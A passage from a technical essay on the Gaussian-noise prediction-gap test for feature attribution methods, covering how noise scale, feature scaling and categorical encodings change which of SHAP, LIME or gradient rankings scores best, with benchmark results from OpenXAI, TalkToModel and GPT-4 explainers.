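There are good reasons to accept the noise test's result. The output responds three times as strongly to $x_1$ as to $x_2$, and a reader who sees a score of zero for $x_1$ may conclude that the model ignores it. That would be a serious mistake for someone who wants to change the output or suspects a measurement error in $x_1$.

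SHAP explains why the output is 2.4 when a typical input gives 1.6, and $x_1$ contributes nothing to that difference. It was never meant to predict the effect of small changes. The gradient's ranking would mislead someone who wanted to explain the difference. Both rankings describe the model correctly, so a low PGI shows that SHAP is a poor guide to sensitivity here, but does not measure whether it got the contributions right.

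This conflict need not be rare. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal variables, a perfect contribution method that uses the averages as its baseline ranks $x_2$ first whenever $|x_2| > 3|x_1|$, which happens for about 20% of inputs. Its average gap at $k = 1$ is 86% of the gradient's. A benchmark would record this as lower faithfulness even though the method made no errors.

For a linear model, one fixed list of features also gets a perfect score for everyone in the data, because the slopes are the same everywhere. The list describes the model's sensitivity accurately, but this is an odd result for a test of explanations meant to be about one person's prediction.

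*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) proves the counterpart of the linear result for tests that replace features with baseline values one at a time. In an additive model, replacing a feature changes the output by a fixed amount, which is also its Shapley value, so sorting by signed Shapley value gives the best area under the curve. As with noise, the result still holds when an increasing function is applied to the sum, so it covers logistic regression. The optimal ranking for the same logistic regression therefore depends on the test. It is the order of $|w_i|$ under noise and the order of $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ under replacement, where $x'$ is the baseline.

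Hama and colleagues also describe two tests that disagree about an image without either being wrong. Inserting the image's pixels into a blurred copy may show that the classification depends on many pixels. Swapping in pixels from an image that someone has altered to fool the classifier may show that changing a few is enough to overturn it. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing sensitivity scores and contribution scores separately, which seems right for the noise test too. (The "sensitivity" in their title is something else, namely how much the explanation changes when the input does. Subhash and colleagues call that explanation sensitivity and distinguish it from model sensitivity.)

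### Dependence that small noise misses

Small noise can also miss an important feature. Suppose a feature $x_1$ runs from 0 to 1 and the model is $f = s(20(x_1 - 0.5))$, using the S-shaped function above. The output is 0.9997 at $x_1 = 0.9$ and almost 0 at $x_1 = 0.1$, so the feature completely decides the prediction. But the curve is nearly flat at 0.9, so noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ produces a gap of only 0.0004.

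A small gap does no harm to a ranking if there is nothing to compare it with. So add a trivial feature $x_2$, also between 0 and 1, which can change the output by at most 0.02:

$$f(x) = s\big(20(x_1 - 0.5)\big) + 0.02\,x_2$$

| Noise scale | Gap for $x_1$ | Gap for $x_2$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | $x_2$ |
| 0.1 | 0.0022 | 0.0016 | $x_1$ |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.005 | $x_1$ |

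At the smallest scale, the trivial feature wins. The first two rows use Agarwal and colleagues' settings from OpenXAI. The library's default is 0.05, and their published faithfulness scores use 0.1. Someone who ran the library with the default setting could get the opposite result on this model.

Decision trees have the same problem more severely, because their output is constant between thresholds. If a feature is a distance $D$ from a split that would change the output by $J$, the gap is $J\,\Phi(-D/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(-D/\sigma)$ is the probability that a normal variable falls more than $D/\sigma$ standard deviations below its mean, which is 0.00135 at three standard deviations and 0.00003 at four. A split three standard deviations away that changes the output by 1 therefore has a larger gap than a split four standard deviations away that changes it by 10. With 100 draws, the noise never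 crosses even the nearer split in 87% of runs, so the measured gap is exactly zero in those runs. Gajewski and colleagues often found true gaps of zero in their tree models when the noise was small, and had to choose an error measure that could handle them.

Interactions can hide a feature in another way. Take $f = x_1x_2 + 0.05\,x_3$ at an input where all three features are zero, which in standardised data means average. Noise on $x_1$ alone changes nothing, because $x_2$ is zero, and the same is true with the two reversed. Noise on both gives a gap of $\frac{2}{\pi}\sigma^2$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the gaps are:

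| Perturbed features | Gap |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 0.0040 |
| $x_3$ with $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 0.0040 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.0064 |

The best single feature is $x_3$, but the best pair leaves it out, so no ranking can be optimal at both $k = 1$ and $k = 2$. In a linear model, one ranking is optimal at every $k$. Averaged over $k$, the ranking with $x_3$ first scores better on the test, even though it splits up the best pair. The best ranking also becomes hard to find. Gajewski and colleagues note that trying every order is infeasible in most cases, and the 11 features of their wine data already have about 40 million orders. Hama and colleagues found that interactions also affect replacement tests, where sorting by Shapley value is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

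### How scaling and noise scale set the result

In a linear model, changing $\sigma$ multiplies every gap by the same factor, so it cannot change which ranking scores best. Scaling the features differently can change this, because adding noise of size $\sigma$ to a scaled feature adds noise of size $\sigma r_i$ to the original one, where $r_i$ is the feature's range under min-max scaling and its standard deviation under standardising. The best-scoring ranking then orders the features by $|w_i|r_i$.

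Suppose income and missed payments in the credit model have the same ranges as before. Their standard deviations are $40,000 for income and 0.5 for missed payments, as could happen if most people never miss a payment and a few miss many.

| Scaling, with $\sigma = 0.1$ | Noise on income | Noise on missed payments | Gap for income | Gap for missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | $20,000 | 1 | 8.0 | 19.9 |
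| Standardised | $4,000 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

For the same model and applicant, missed payments rank first under min-max scaling and income ranks first after standardising. The skew causes this difference, because a tenth of the range is half a standard deviation for income but two standard deviations for missed payments. Min-max noise of 0.1 is therefore not small for missed payments, even if it is for income.

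Under min-max scaling, one very rich applicant can reverse the verdict on an explanation of another applicant's score. If the data included an income of $600,000, the gap for income would triple to 23.9, and income would rank first here too. In a large dataset, a single extreme value affects standardising less, though a heavy tail still inflates the standard deviation.

Gradients also change with the units, so a tester should compute them with respect to the scaled features. Contributions such as $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ are the same in any units. A contribution method may therefore pass the test under one scaling and fail it under another, even though its scores are the same.

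In nonlinear models the noise scale matters too, because it determines how much of the curve the test covers. Gajewski and colleagues built rankings directly from the squared gap, adding the feature that raised it most at each step, and compared them with SHAP's. On the larger tree ensemble for Californian house prices, the two rankings had the same top feature for 19% of inputs when $\sigma$ was 0.1 standard deviations, 30% at 0.3 and 57% at 1. Agreement on the top feature also rose with $\sigma$ for the wine and Parkinson's data, probably because wide noise reaches many of the thresholds that SHAP takes into account when it treats a feature as absent.

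A ranking built for one noise scale can do badly at another. On the wine data with $\sigma = 1$, PGI² was 0.302 for the ranking built for that scale, 0.221 for SHAP, and only 0.192 for the ranking built for $\sigma = 0.1$. In the same comparison, SHAP also beat the ranking built for $\sigma = 0.1$ on the housing data, but not on the Parkinson's data.

Wide noise can reveal that a feature matters when narrow noise misses it, but it also creates unrealistic inputs. In the S-shaped example, $\sigma = 0.3$ was enough to reveal that $x_1$ matters, yet it pushes 37% of the noisy values above 1, the largest value the feature can take. No single $\sigma$ avoids both problems, so it is better to report results for several. If a ranking wins at every scale from 0.05 to 0.5, the choice of scale doesn't explain its success. If the winner changes with the scale, one ranking is better for small changes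 and the other for large ones.

Reporting several settings also makes it harder for researchers to pick the one in which their preferred method does best. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three attribution methods on images of handwritten digits, using a deletion test where lower scores are better. When the test replaced pixels with uniform noise, the plain gradient did best with 20.2 and layer-wise relevance propagation did worst with 25.2. When it blurred the pixels, layer-wise relevance propagation did best with 19.3 and the gradient scored 23.0. Both perturbations are common in published work, so a reader would have no reason to suspect either choice. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods across many settings and combining the ranks. This is a sensible defence against cherry-picking, but a combined rank hides which settings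 each method does well in, so the separate scores are worth publishing too.

### Attribution methods as approximations under different noise

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a general account of why the perturbation decides the winner. They show that eight common attribution methods all do the same thing: make altered copies of the input and find the linear model $g$ that best matches $f$ on those copies. In symbols, each method solves

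$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\;\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

where $x_0$ is the input, $\xi$ is the random alteration, $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of linear models and $\ell$ measures the mismatch. The mismatch is either the squared difference in output or the squared difference in slope. The attribution is the weights of $g^*$.

Three of the eight methods have not come up yet. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. C-LIME is a version of LIME that makes its copies by adding Gaussian noise. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero and records the change in output.

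| Method | How it alters the input | Attribution for $f = w \cdot x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adds Gaussian noise, with $\sigma$ shrinking to zero | $w_i$ |
| SmoothGrad, C-LIME | Adds Gaussian noise | $w_i$ |
| Integrated gradients | Multiplies all features by one random number between 0 and 1 | $w_ix_i$ |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies all features by a number very close to 1 | $w_ix_i$ |
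| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | Sets features to zero at random | $w_ix_i$ |

The last column again shows the distinction between sensitivity and contribution, with zero as the baseline. The framework does not cover every method. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, depends on how a network computes its output, so two networks that give the same output for every input can get different attributions.

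Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case error that any model in $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation $g^*$ matches $f$ on one set of altered copies, there is another set on which its worst error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. This holds because $g^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{G}$, so its error must be that large at some input, and the copies in the second set can be spread along the straight line from $x_0$ to that input.

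The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The bad input may be far from $x_0$ and of no interest. When $f$ is linear, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and the theorem holds trivially. The theorem also concerns how accurately $g^*$ predicts the output, whereas the noise test uses only the order of the features. In logistic regression, for example, a linear approximation gets worse as the noise grows, but ranking features by $|w|$ stays optimal under Gaussian noise of any size.

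Han and colleagues trained neural networks on the HELOC data and on a World Health Organization dataset for predicting life expectancy from 20 features. They explained 100 predictions per model and perturbed the top-ranked or bottom-ranked features, either by setting them to zero or by adding Gaussian noise. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when noise was added. The pattern held across datasets and models, and for both the top and the bottom features. LIME did worse with noise because the version they used set features to zero to generate its explanations.

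*Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) similarly predicts that each of two versions of the Shapley value will do better on a test that treats absent features the way that version does. One version replaces absent features without regard to the remaining features, and the other takes the remaining features into account.

### When LIME uses the test's own noise

LIME can also sample Gaussian noise around the input, as it does in OpenXAI. Agarwal and colleagues set the standard deviation of LIME's and SmoothGrad's samples to 0.1, the same as that of the test's noise.

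*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) studied this Gaussian form of LIME and its link to SmoothGrad. Fitting a linear model to noisy copies by least squares gives, with enough samples,

$$w = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon\, f(x + \epsilon)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x + \epsilon)\big]$$

The second step uses Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian variables. The right-hand side is SmoothGrad, so LIME estimates the average slope over the noisy inputs and approaches the gradient as $\sigma$ shrinks. The gradient for the credit applicant's address is 0, but 23% of draws from the noise used earlier land where the slope is 4, so this form of LIME gives the address a score of about 0.9. OpenXAI's LIME also gives more weight to closer samples, so it does not match the test exactly.

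This gives LIME an advantage over SHAP that has little to do with how accurately either method estimates what it is designed to estimate. LIME estimates how the model responds to one kind of noise, and the test measures the response to that same noise. SHAP estimates the effect of setting features to baseline values, which the test never does. A comparison between them therefore partly reflects how the benchmark configured LIME. Running LIME with zero replacement, or with noise of another size, would show how much of its lead comes from matching the test's noise.

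The arrangement is not circular, however, because LIME minimises the error of a linear fit rather than maximising the gap, and the two objectives can conflict. For $f = x_1^2 + 0.05\,x_2$ at $x_1 = 0$, the average slope for $x_1$ is zero because the curve rises equally on both sides. LIME therefore ranks $x_2$ first, even with unlimited samples and exactly matching noise. But with $\sigma = 0.1$, the gap is larger for $x_1$ (0.01) than for $x_2$ (0.004). A high score for LIME therefore shows that average slopes order the features well under this noise.

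Agarwal and colleagues also computed integrated gradients without the final multiplication by the distance from the baseline. This gives an average slope, which for logistic regression is proportional to $w$ and so ranks the features in the optimal order. Only two of the six attribution methods in the benchmark, SHAP and gradient times input, therefore measure contribution.

The choice also affects TalkToModel, which uses the prediction gap to decide which explanation a user sees. With small noise and a smooth model, it will tend to pick the candidate whose ranking is closest to the gradient's. That suits a user who asks what would change a prediction, but a candidate that the system rejected may be more useful to someone who asks why an applicant scored below average.

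### Later work

Sarpong and Commey turn the argument of Han and colleagues into a rule for reporting. They argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct until the assumptions behind each are stated, including the distribution of perturbations, and they propose a ten-item checklist for stating them. By the same reasoning, anyone who publishes a PGI should also report the noise distribution, its scale and how the features were scaled.

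*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that an attribution for a single input supports no definite conclusion about a complex model, such as a deep network or a random forest, unless one also assumes that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. The bound on the gradient approximation above shows why. If the second derivative has a known limit $M$, the gradient at one input constrains the output throughout a neighbourhood, but without a limit the output could be anything a short distance away. The paper concludes that attributions need additional information to be useful. The prediction gap can supply some of it, because it comes from running the model at many points around the input. However, it averages over those points, so it can miss a rare but drastic change in the output.

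## What benchmark comparisons with the test have found

Agarwal and colleagues built OpenXAI because earlier claims about which attribution methods work were based mostly on small experiments. The benchmark compares six methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, gradient times input, LIME and SHAP) with a baseline that ranks features by random scores. It uses seven real datasets, on lending, income, bail and health, and one artificial dataset. Each dataset comes with a logistic regression model and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The published scores are averages over up to 1,000 test inputs.

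The table gives results for the HELOC credit data, the artificial data and the Pima diabetes data. The artificial data has 20 independent features and ten well-separated clusters of points. The Pima data has eight features for 768 patients, about 150 of them in the test set.

| Ranking | HELOC, logistic: PGI | PGU | Artificial, logistic: PGI | PGU | Pima, network: PGI | PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
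| Gradient | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.055 |
| LIME | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| Gradient times input | 0.046 | 0.096 | 0.086 | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.058 |
| SHAP | 0.045 | 0.096 | 0.086 | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.069 |
| Random | 0.039 | 0.098 | 0.047 | 0.122 | 0.034 | 0.084 |

Averaged over all datasets and models, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME had the highest PGI, but the test barely separates them. On the HELOC network, for example, they scored 0.081, 0.082 and 0.081, with standard errors of 0.003.

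### Why SHAP scores close to random on HELOC

For logistic regression, the benchmark also compares each attribution with a "ground truth", the model's coefficients. The model's gradient is proportional to its coefficients, so the gradient's ranking matches this ground truth perfectly on HELOC. SHAP's rank correlation with the coefficients is 0.29 on HELOC and 0.87 on the artificial data. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and a random order would give about 0.

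PGI doesn't use the coefficients, but it gives high scores to the same ranking here, so both measures score SHAP on sensitivity. Their agreement follows from the mathematics, so it adds little evidence that either one measures faithfulness well.

SHAP and gradient times input have nearly the same scores in the two logistic regression columns, which suggests that SHAP's baseline was zero. With that baseline and min-max scaling, a feature contributes zero for any applicant who has its lowest value, however large its coefficient. The artificial features mostly follow bell curves, so few of their values lie near the minimum. This is probably why SHAP's ranking stays much closer to the coefficients on the artificial data.

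Estimation error is unlikely to be the main reason for SHAP's low score, because gradient times input needs no sampling and still scores only 0.046 on HELOC. Even an exact calculation of contributions from this baseline would look almost random on this test. SHAP's low score is therefore evidence only about sensitivity, and a different baseline could produce a quite different score.

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object to using coefficients as ground truth because this compares every input's explanation with the same list. They also point out that agreement in rank and sign ignores how much the coefficients differ. An explanation of a model with coefficients 0.7 and 0.3 would get the same score if the coefficients were 0.99 and 0.01. The first objection holds for contributions but not for a linear model's sensitivity, which is the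 same for every input.

Their alternative, AXE, uses only real data. It finds the neighbours of the input being explained, meaning the inputs most similar to it on the top-ranked features, and checks whether the model's outputs for them predict its output for that input. For one diabetes prediction by a network trained on the Pima data, SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. SHAP scored highest here but had the lowest PGI of the six methods on OpenXAI's Pima network. However, one prediction is weak evidence, and with five neighbours the AXE score can change only in steps of 0.2.

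### Reading a score against random and the best possible

A PGI value means little by itself. The gradient's ranking scores 0.021 for the Pima logistic regression model, the highest of any method for that model, while a random ranking scores 0.039 on HELOC. The HELOC score is higher because that model's output changes more under noise and the test adds noise to more features.

A more useful figure is how far a method gets from the random score towards the best attainable one:

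$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{best score} - \text{random score}}$$

The same formula works for PGU, because the numerator and denominator both change sign. In the small credit model at $k = 1$, noise on income, missed payments and years at the address changes the score by an average of 8.0, 19.9 and 2.1 points respectively, so a random ranking has an expected gap of 10.0. The ranking with missed payments first has a share of 100%, while the one with income first has a share of −20%, worse than random, although it is correct about contributions from a baseline of zero.

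Applied to SHAP's PGI in OpenXAI, with the best-scoring method standing in for the best attainable ranking, the formula gives:

| Dataset and model | Random | SHAP | Best method | SHAP's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.076 | 16% |
| HELOC, network | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.082 | 5% |
| Artificial, logistic | 0.047 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 80% |
| Artificial, network | 0.053 | 0.092 | 0.117 | 61% |
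| Pima, logistic | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 25% |
| Pima, network | 0.034 | 0.056 | 0.074 | 55% |

The range is so wide that an average over datasets would barely help predict how well SHAP will do on a new one. The 25% figure is also very rough, since rounding to three decimals could change it by ten percentage points or more.

For logistic regression on continuous features, the best method in the table is the best possible, because it ranks features by the coefficients. For a network, an untried ranking may do better than any in the table, so the shares for networks are probably too high. Building a ranking directly from the gap, as Gajewski and colleagues did for tree models, would give a stricter upper reference point.

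Sampling error also affects these comparisons. On the Pima network, SHAP's average PGI is 0.018 below LIME's, and the two averages have standard errors of 0.006 and 0.007. If the averages were independent, the difference would be only about twice its standard error. But the test uses the same patients and the same noise for both methods, so comparing them patient by patient would probably be more precise.

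### When a random ranking does well

Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen (2024), in *From Movements to Metrics*, applied PGI to a network that recognises human actions from the positions of body joints. They compared CAM and Grad-CAM, which score each joint using the network's internal activations, with a random ranking. They moved the selected joints a fixed distance in a random direction. The distances ranged from 2.5 cm, which is within the camera's usual error, to 80 cm.

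The network recognised the action "writing" in only 174 of 272 recordings. For this action, the random ranking had a higher PGI than both CAM and Grad-CAM at every distance except 80 cm, though both methods beat it on PGU. The network's probabilities hardly changed even when the joints were moved a long way, and Pellano and colleagues concluded that tests based on changes in the output are unreliable for this model. But CAM and Grad-CAM may also rank the joints badly, and the loss to a random ranking isn't enough to tell whether the attribution or the test is at fault.

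Rawal and colleagues reran OpenXAI on four of its datasets and report that PGI and PGU rank random explanations "particularly well". This seems inconsistent with the benchmark's published HELOC scores, where the random ranking comes last on both measures. For logistic regression on continuous features, a random ranking can beat the gradient ranking only through sampling error, so such a result on HELOC would suggest that the software ran the test incorrectly. The other three datasets contain discrete features, to which the proof for Gaussian noise doesn't apply.

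In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) introduce a new attribution method but decline to report its official OpenXAI scores, arguing that the metrics favour explanations that are the same for every input. Instead, they took a model that predicts the outcome of court appeals and measured how well each method's attributions matched passages that human annotators had marked as important. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, their method scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74, integrated gradients 0.65 and LIME 0.62. SHAP scored higher than LIME, but this comparison measures plausibility, so it can't settle which method is more faithful.

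Their complaint does suggest a second baseline, a fixed ranking used for every input, such as features ordered by average importance across the dataset. Beating a random ranking shows that a method has found features the model generally relies on. The method must also beat the fixed ranking to show that it has found something specific to individual predictions.

### TalkToModel's choice among five explanations

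Slack and colleagues used the fudge score to estimate how much users gain when TalkToModel selects an explanation for them. For each prediction in three datasets, they compared the highest-scoring of five candidate explanations (four versions of LIME, and SHAP) with the median and the worst. The datasets included COMPAS, which contains criminal records for predicting reoffending, and German Credit, which contains data on loan applicants.

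| Dataset | Median candidate, below the best | Worst candidate, below the best |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 55% | 69% |
| Pima diabetes | 23% | 55% |
| German Credit | 5% | 57% |

On German Credit, most of the candidates were nearly as good as the best, so choosing among them mainly helps the user avoid one or two bad ones. On COMPAS, even the median candidate lost more than half the score on average. The standard deviation of that loss was 41 percentage points, so the loss must have been small for some people and nearly total for others.

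For comparison, OpenXAI's random ranking had a PGI 54% below the best method's on the Pima network, so TalkToModel's worst candidate for a diabetes prediction may be little better than random. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, noise scales and cut-offs.

A bigger problem is that Slack and colleagues selected and evaluated the explanations with the same score. The highest of five scores can never be below the median, so the study would have found a benefit even if the candidates had been worthless. If the five candidates were random rankings of the credit model's three features, then in 74% of cases at least one would put missed payments first and another would put the address first. The worst candidate would then score 89% below the best at $k = 1$. The study's percentages therefore show that the candidates differ a lot on this score, but not that the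 chosen explanation is better in any other respect. Scoring the chosen explanation with a different test, or checking whether it helps users predict the model's behaviour, would provide better evidence.

The study also gives absolute gains, but these figures are unusable. For diabetes, the reported gain over the worst candidate (0.002) is smaller than the gain over the median (0.035), which is impossible.

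### Explanations written by language models

Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (*In-Context Explainers*, 2023) used PGI and PGU to test whether a language model can serve as an attribution method. They gave GPT-4 sixteen slightly altered copies of an input and the resulting changes in another model's prediction, then asked it to rank the most important features. They replaced the feature names with letters so that GPT-4 could not rely on general knowledge about what matters in lending or crime. In one version of the prompt, they also asked it to rate each feature in turn and keep a running ranking.

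The table shows PGI for this guided version on two datasets, Blood (four features of blood donors) and Recidivism (six features of defendants). The scores are averages over 100 test inputs, with $\sigma = 0.1$, 10,000 noise draws and $k$ from 1 to 3. The network has three hidden layers.

| Ranking | Blood, logistic | Blood, network | Recidivism, logistic | Recidivism, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
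| LIME | 0.042 | 0.116 | 0.106 | 0.149 |
| GPT-4, guided | 0.041 | 0.104 | 0.103 | 0.146 |
| SHAP | 0.036 | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
| Random | 0.026 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.092 |

GPT-4 scores more than 90% of the way from random to LIME in three of the four columns. On the Blood network it scores 54% of the way, but the standard errors are about 0.013, as large as the gap between GPT-4 and LIME. Random rankings also do well on Blood because the largest $k$ includes three of the four features.

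These scores are less impressive than they look. On the Recidivism logistic regression model, GPT-4 put the right feature in the right position only about 28% of the time, yet its PGI was almost perfect. Kroeger and colleagues found that it tended to list features of similar importance in alphabetical order. Swapping two features with similar coefficients hardly changes the prediction gap, so such mistakes barely lower the score. GPT-4's examples also came from Gaussian noise with the same $\sigma$ as the test, an advantage that LIME shares in OpenXAI.

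In another experiment, the prompt contained a few inputs with feature rankings from an existing method, and GPT-4 had to rank the features for a new input. With rankings from LIME as examples, it scored 0.115 on the Recidivism logistic regression model, against 0.116 for LIME. But LIME had ranked the features in the order of the coefficients for every defendant, so a fixed ranking would have scored as well as LIME, and GPT-4 only had to copy the ranking in its examples.

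Kroeger and colleagues adapted the test to text by deleting the three highest-ranked words. On film reviews, GPT-4 scored 0.332 with the plain prompt, LIME 0.486 and a random ranking 0.291. Six methods based on the classifier's gradients and activations scored below random, from 0.140 to 0.229. The difference from random is within sampling error for the best of the six but far outside it for the worst. A score clearly below random means that a method favoured words with unusually little effect, rather than merely failing to find the important ones. This may come from how the researchers combined many internal values into one score per word.

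A language model that knows the feature names can also score well by guessing. It may name glucose as the main reason for a diabetes prediction without examining the predictive model, and it will often be right. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tested for this on TalkToModel's datasets by removing the most important feature that a language model would expect to matter, then retraining the predictive model. On a faithfulness scale where a random explanation is expected to score 0.5, a language model without special safeguards fell from 0.74 to 0.60. TalkToModel stayed at 0.65, and a system that checks each claim in its draft answer with explanation tools went from 0.70 to 0.71. The language model without safeguards dropped from first to last of the three, so much of its apparent faithfulness probably came from prior knowledge.

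## Categorical features

Gaussian noise makes small changes to numbers, so it doesn't suit categorical features, which can't change by small amounts. Suppose the lender also records housing, using 0 for an owner, 1 for an applicant with a mortgage, 2 for a renter and 3 for anyone else. Noise could turn a renter's 2 into 1.7, which doesn't match any category. The result would also depend on the arbitrary order of the codes.

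A feature with only two values, 0 and 1, doesn't have the problem of order, but it has no values in between. Decision trees usually split such a feature at 0.5. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ crosses that threshold about once in 3.5 million draws, so the feature's measured gap would be zero even if it determined every prediction. TalkToModel and OpenXAI therefore use a different rule for categorical features.

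### Redrawing and flipping

Slack and colleagues keep a categorical feature's value in 70% of draws and replace it with a random value from its column of the dataset in the other 30%. The replacement can match the original value, so if half the applicants have a 0 and half have a 1, the value changes in only 15% of draws and moves by 0.15 on average. With $\sigma = 0.05$, a continuous feature that also runs from 0 to 1 moves by only 0.04 on average. In a linear model, the binary feature would therefore outrank a continuous feature with three times its weight.

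The paper's supplement gives a different rule: the feature changes to another value 30% of the time. That doubles the binary feature's average movement to 0.30. If the noise scale of 0.05 is a variance, the continuous feature moves by 0.18 on average, slightly more than the binary feature's 0.15 under redrawing. Depending on which rule applies and how the noise scale is read, a balanced binary feature moves anywhere from slightly less than a continuous one to 7.5 times as much.

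Agarwal and colleagues tried to make perturbations of discrete and continuous features comparable. They flip a discrete feature with probability $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which is 0.08 for $\sigma = 0.1$. A flip moves a 0/1 feature by 1, so the feature moves by 0.08 on average, as a continuous feature does under the noise. Unlike the fixed 30%, this flip probability changes with $\sigma$. The library's default settings don't quite follow the rule, because they combine $\sigma = 0.05$ with a flip probability of 0.03, where the formula gives 0.04.

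The two types match only in their average movement:

| For a weight of 1, with $\sigma = 0.1$ | Continuous feature | Binary feature |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute change in output | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Average squared change in output | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Standard error of the gap with 100 draws | 7.6% | 34% |

Perturbation changes a continuous feature slightly in every draw but flips a binary feature in only a few, and each flip is a large change. Gajewski and colleagues use a squared gap, under which a binary feature with a weight of 0.35 ties with a continuous feature with a weight of 1. No flip probability can match the two features on both squared and absolute gaps. A probability of 0.01 would equalise the squared changes but make the binary feature's absolute gap eight times too small.

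The match also fails in logistic regression, because a flip is large enough to cross the curved part of the logistic function. Take one continuous and one binary feature, each with a weight of 3. For an applicant whose weighted sum is 0, where the curve is steepest, the gap is 0.059 for the continuous feature and 0.036 for the binary one. For an applicant whose weighted sum is −3, where the curve is nearly flat, the continuous feature's gap falls to 0.011, but the binary feature's gap is still 0.036 if the flip raises her score. Ranking by the size of the weights is therefore not optimal for every input, although it was with Gaussian noise alone.

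### Perturbing several features together

Even in a linear model, the match holds only for one feature at a time. Suppose a model has two continuous features with a weight of 1 each and a binary feature with a weight of 0.9. At $k = 1$, a continuous feature correctly comes first, with a gap of 0.080 against 0.072. At $k = 2$, the result is wrong:

| Perturbed features | Gap |
|---|---|
| Both continuous features | 0.113 |
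| One continuous feature and the binary one | 0.145 |

The formula for linear models gives $0.080 \times \sqrt{2} = 0.113$ for the two continuous features, whose noise partly cancels. A flip is so much larger than the noise that hardly anything cancels. In the 92% of draws without a flip, the average change is 0.080 from the continuous feature, and in the other 8% it is about 0.9. Together these give

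$$0.92 \times 0.080 + 0.08 \times 0.9 \approx 0.145$$

The ranking that puts the binary feature second therefore does better than the one that follows the weights, and it is still 9% better after averaging over all three values of $k$. The error also occurs when the weights are far apart. By the same calculation, any binary feature with a weight above 0.49 does better in second place than a continuous feature with a weight of 1.

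### One-hot encoding

Many models need numeric inputs but should not treat categories as ordered. One-hot encoding replaces a categorical feature with one 0/1 column per category, exactly one of which is 1. For example, housing becomes four columns (owner, mortgage, renter, other), and a renter is encoded as $(0, 0, 1, 0)$.

Changing a renter into an owner requires two flips. If a test flips each of the four housing columns independently with probability 0.08, at least one column changes in 28% of draws. Only about 6% of those changes produce a valid category. About two thirds give the applicant two kinds of housing at once, and 22% give her none. If only one of the four columns is among the top $k$, every change is invalid.

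Agarwal and colleagues give a flip probability for discrete features but don't mention keeping a category's columns together, so their benchmark may well flip those columns independently. German Credit is the dataset most exposed to this problem, because it is the only one they describe as expanding under one-hot encoding, from 20 features to 60.

Analysts often drop one column, so that a row of zeros stands for the dropped category. This helps some categories more than others. If the dropped category is "renter", 92% of the changes to a renter's three remaining columns are valid, but only 36% of the changes to an owner's are. The quality of the test therefore depends on which category the analyst drops.

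Invalid categories can also make an explanation's score depend on how the model treats inputs that no real applicant could have. Suppose the credit model adds points for housing, and a second version adds 10 more points for every category but takes 10 points off everyone's total. Both versions give every applicant the same credit score.

| | Owner | Mortgage | Renter | Other | Renter's gap, columns flipped | Renter's gap, category swapped |
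|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 12 | 8 | 0 | −4 | 1.8 | 0.73 |
| Second version | 22 | 18 | 10 | 6 | 4.2 | 0.73 |

The last column comes from swapping the whole category with probability 0.08 and choosing the new one in proportion to its frequency. In this example, owners, mortgage holders and renters each make up 30% of applicants, and the rest make up 10%. Flipping the columns separately makes housing look more than twice as important in the second version as in the first, although both versions give the same output for any given applicant. The gradient for the renter column also differs, at 0 in one version and 10 in the other. Training may produce one version rather than another because of something as trivial as the random starting weights.

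Flipping each column separately also adds more noise to housing than to a feature with a single column. At least one of housing's columns changes in 28% of draws, compared with 8% for a single column, and a categorical feature with more possible values would change even more often.

### Combining the columns' scores

An attribution method run on one-hot data returns a score for each column. Before ranking the features, a tester has to turn these into one score per original feature, and the right way to do so depends on what the method measures.

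Contributions should be added with their signs kept. With the average applicant as baseline, each column's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the column's average. For a renter, the first version of the model gives −3.6 for the owner column, −2.4 for mortgage, 0 for renter and 0.4 for other. These add up to −5.6, the difference between a renter's housing points and the average. The second version gives quite different scores for the columns (−6.6, −5.4, 7 and −0.6), but they also add up to −5.6.

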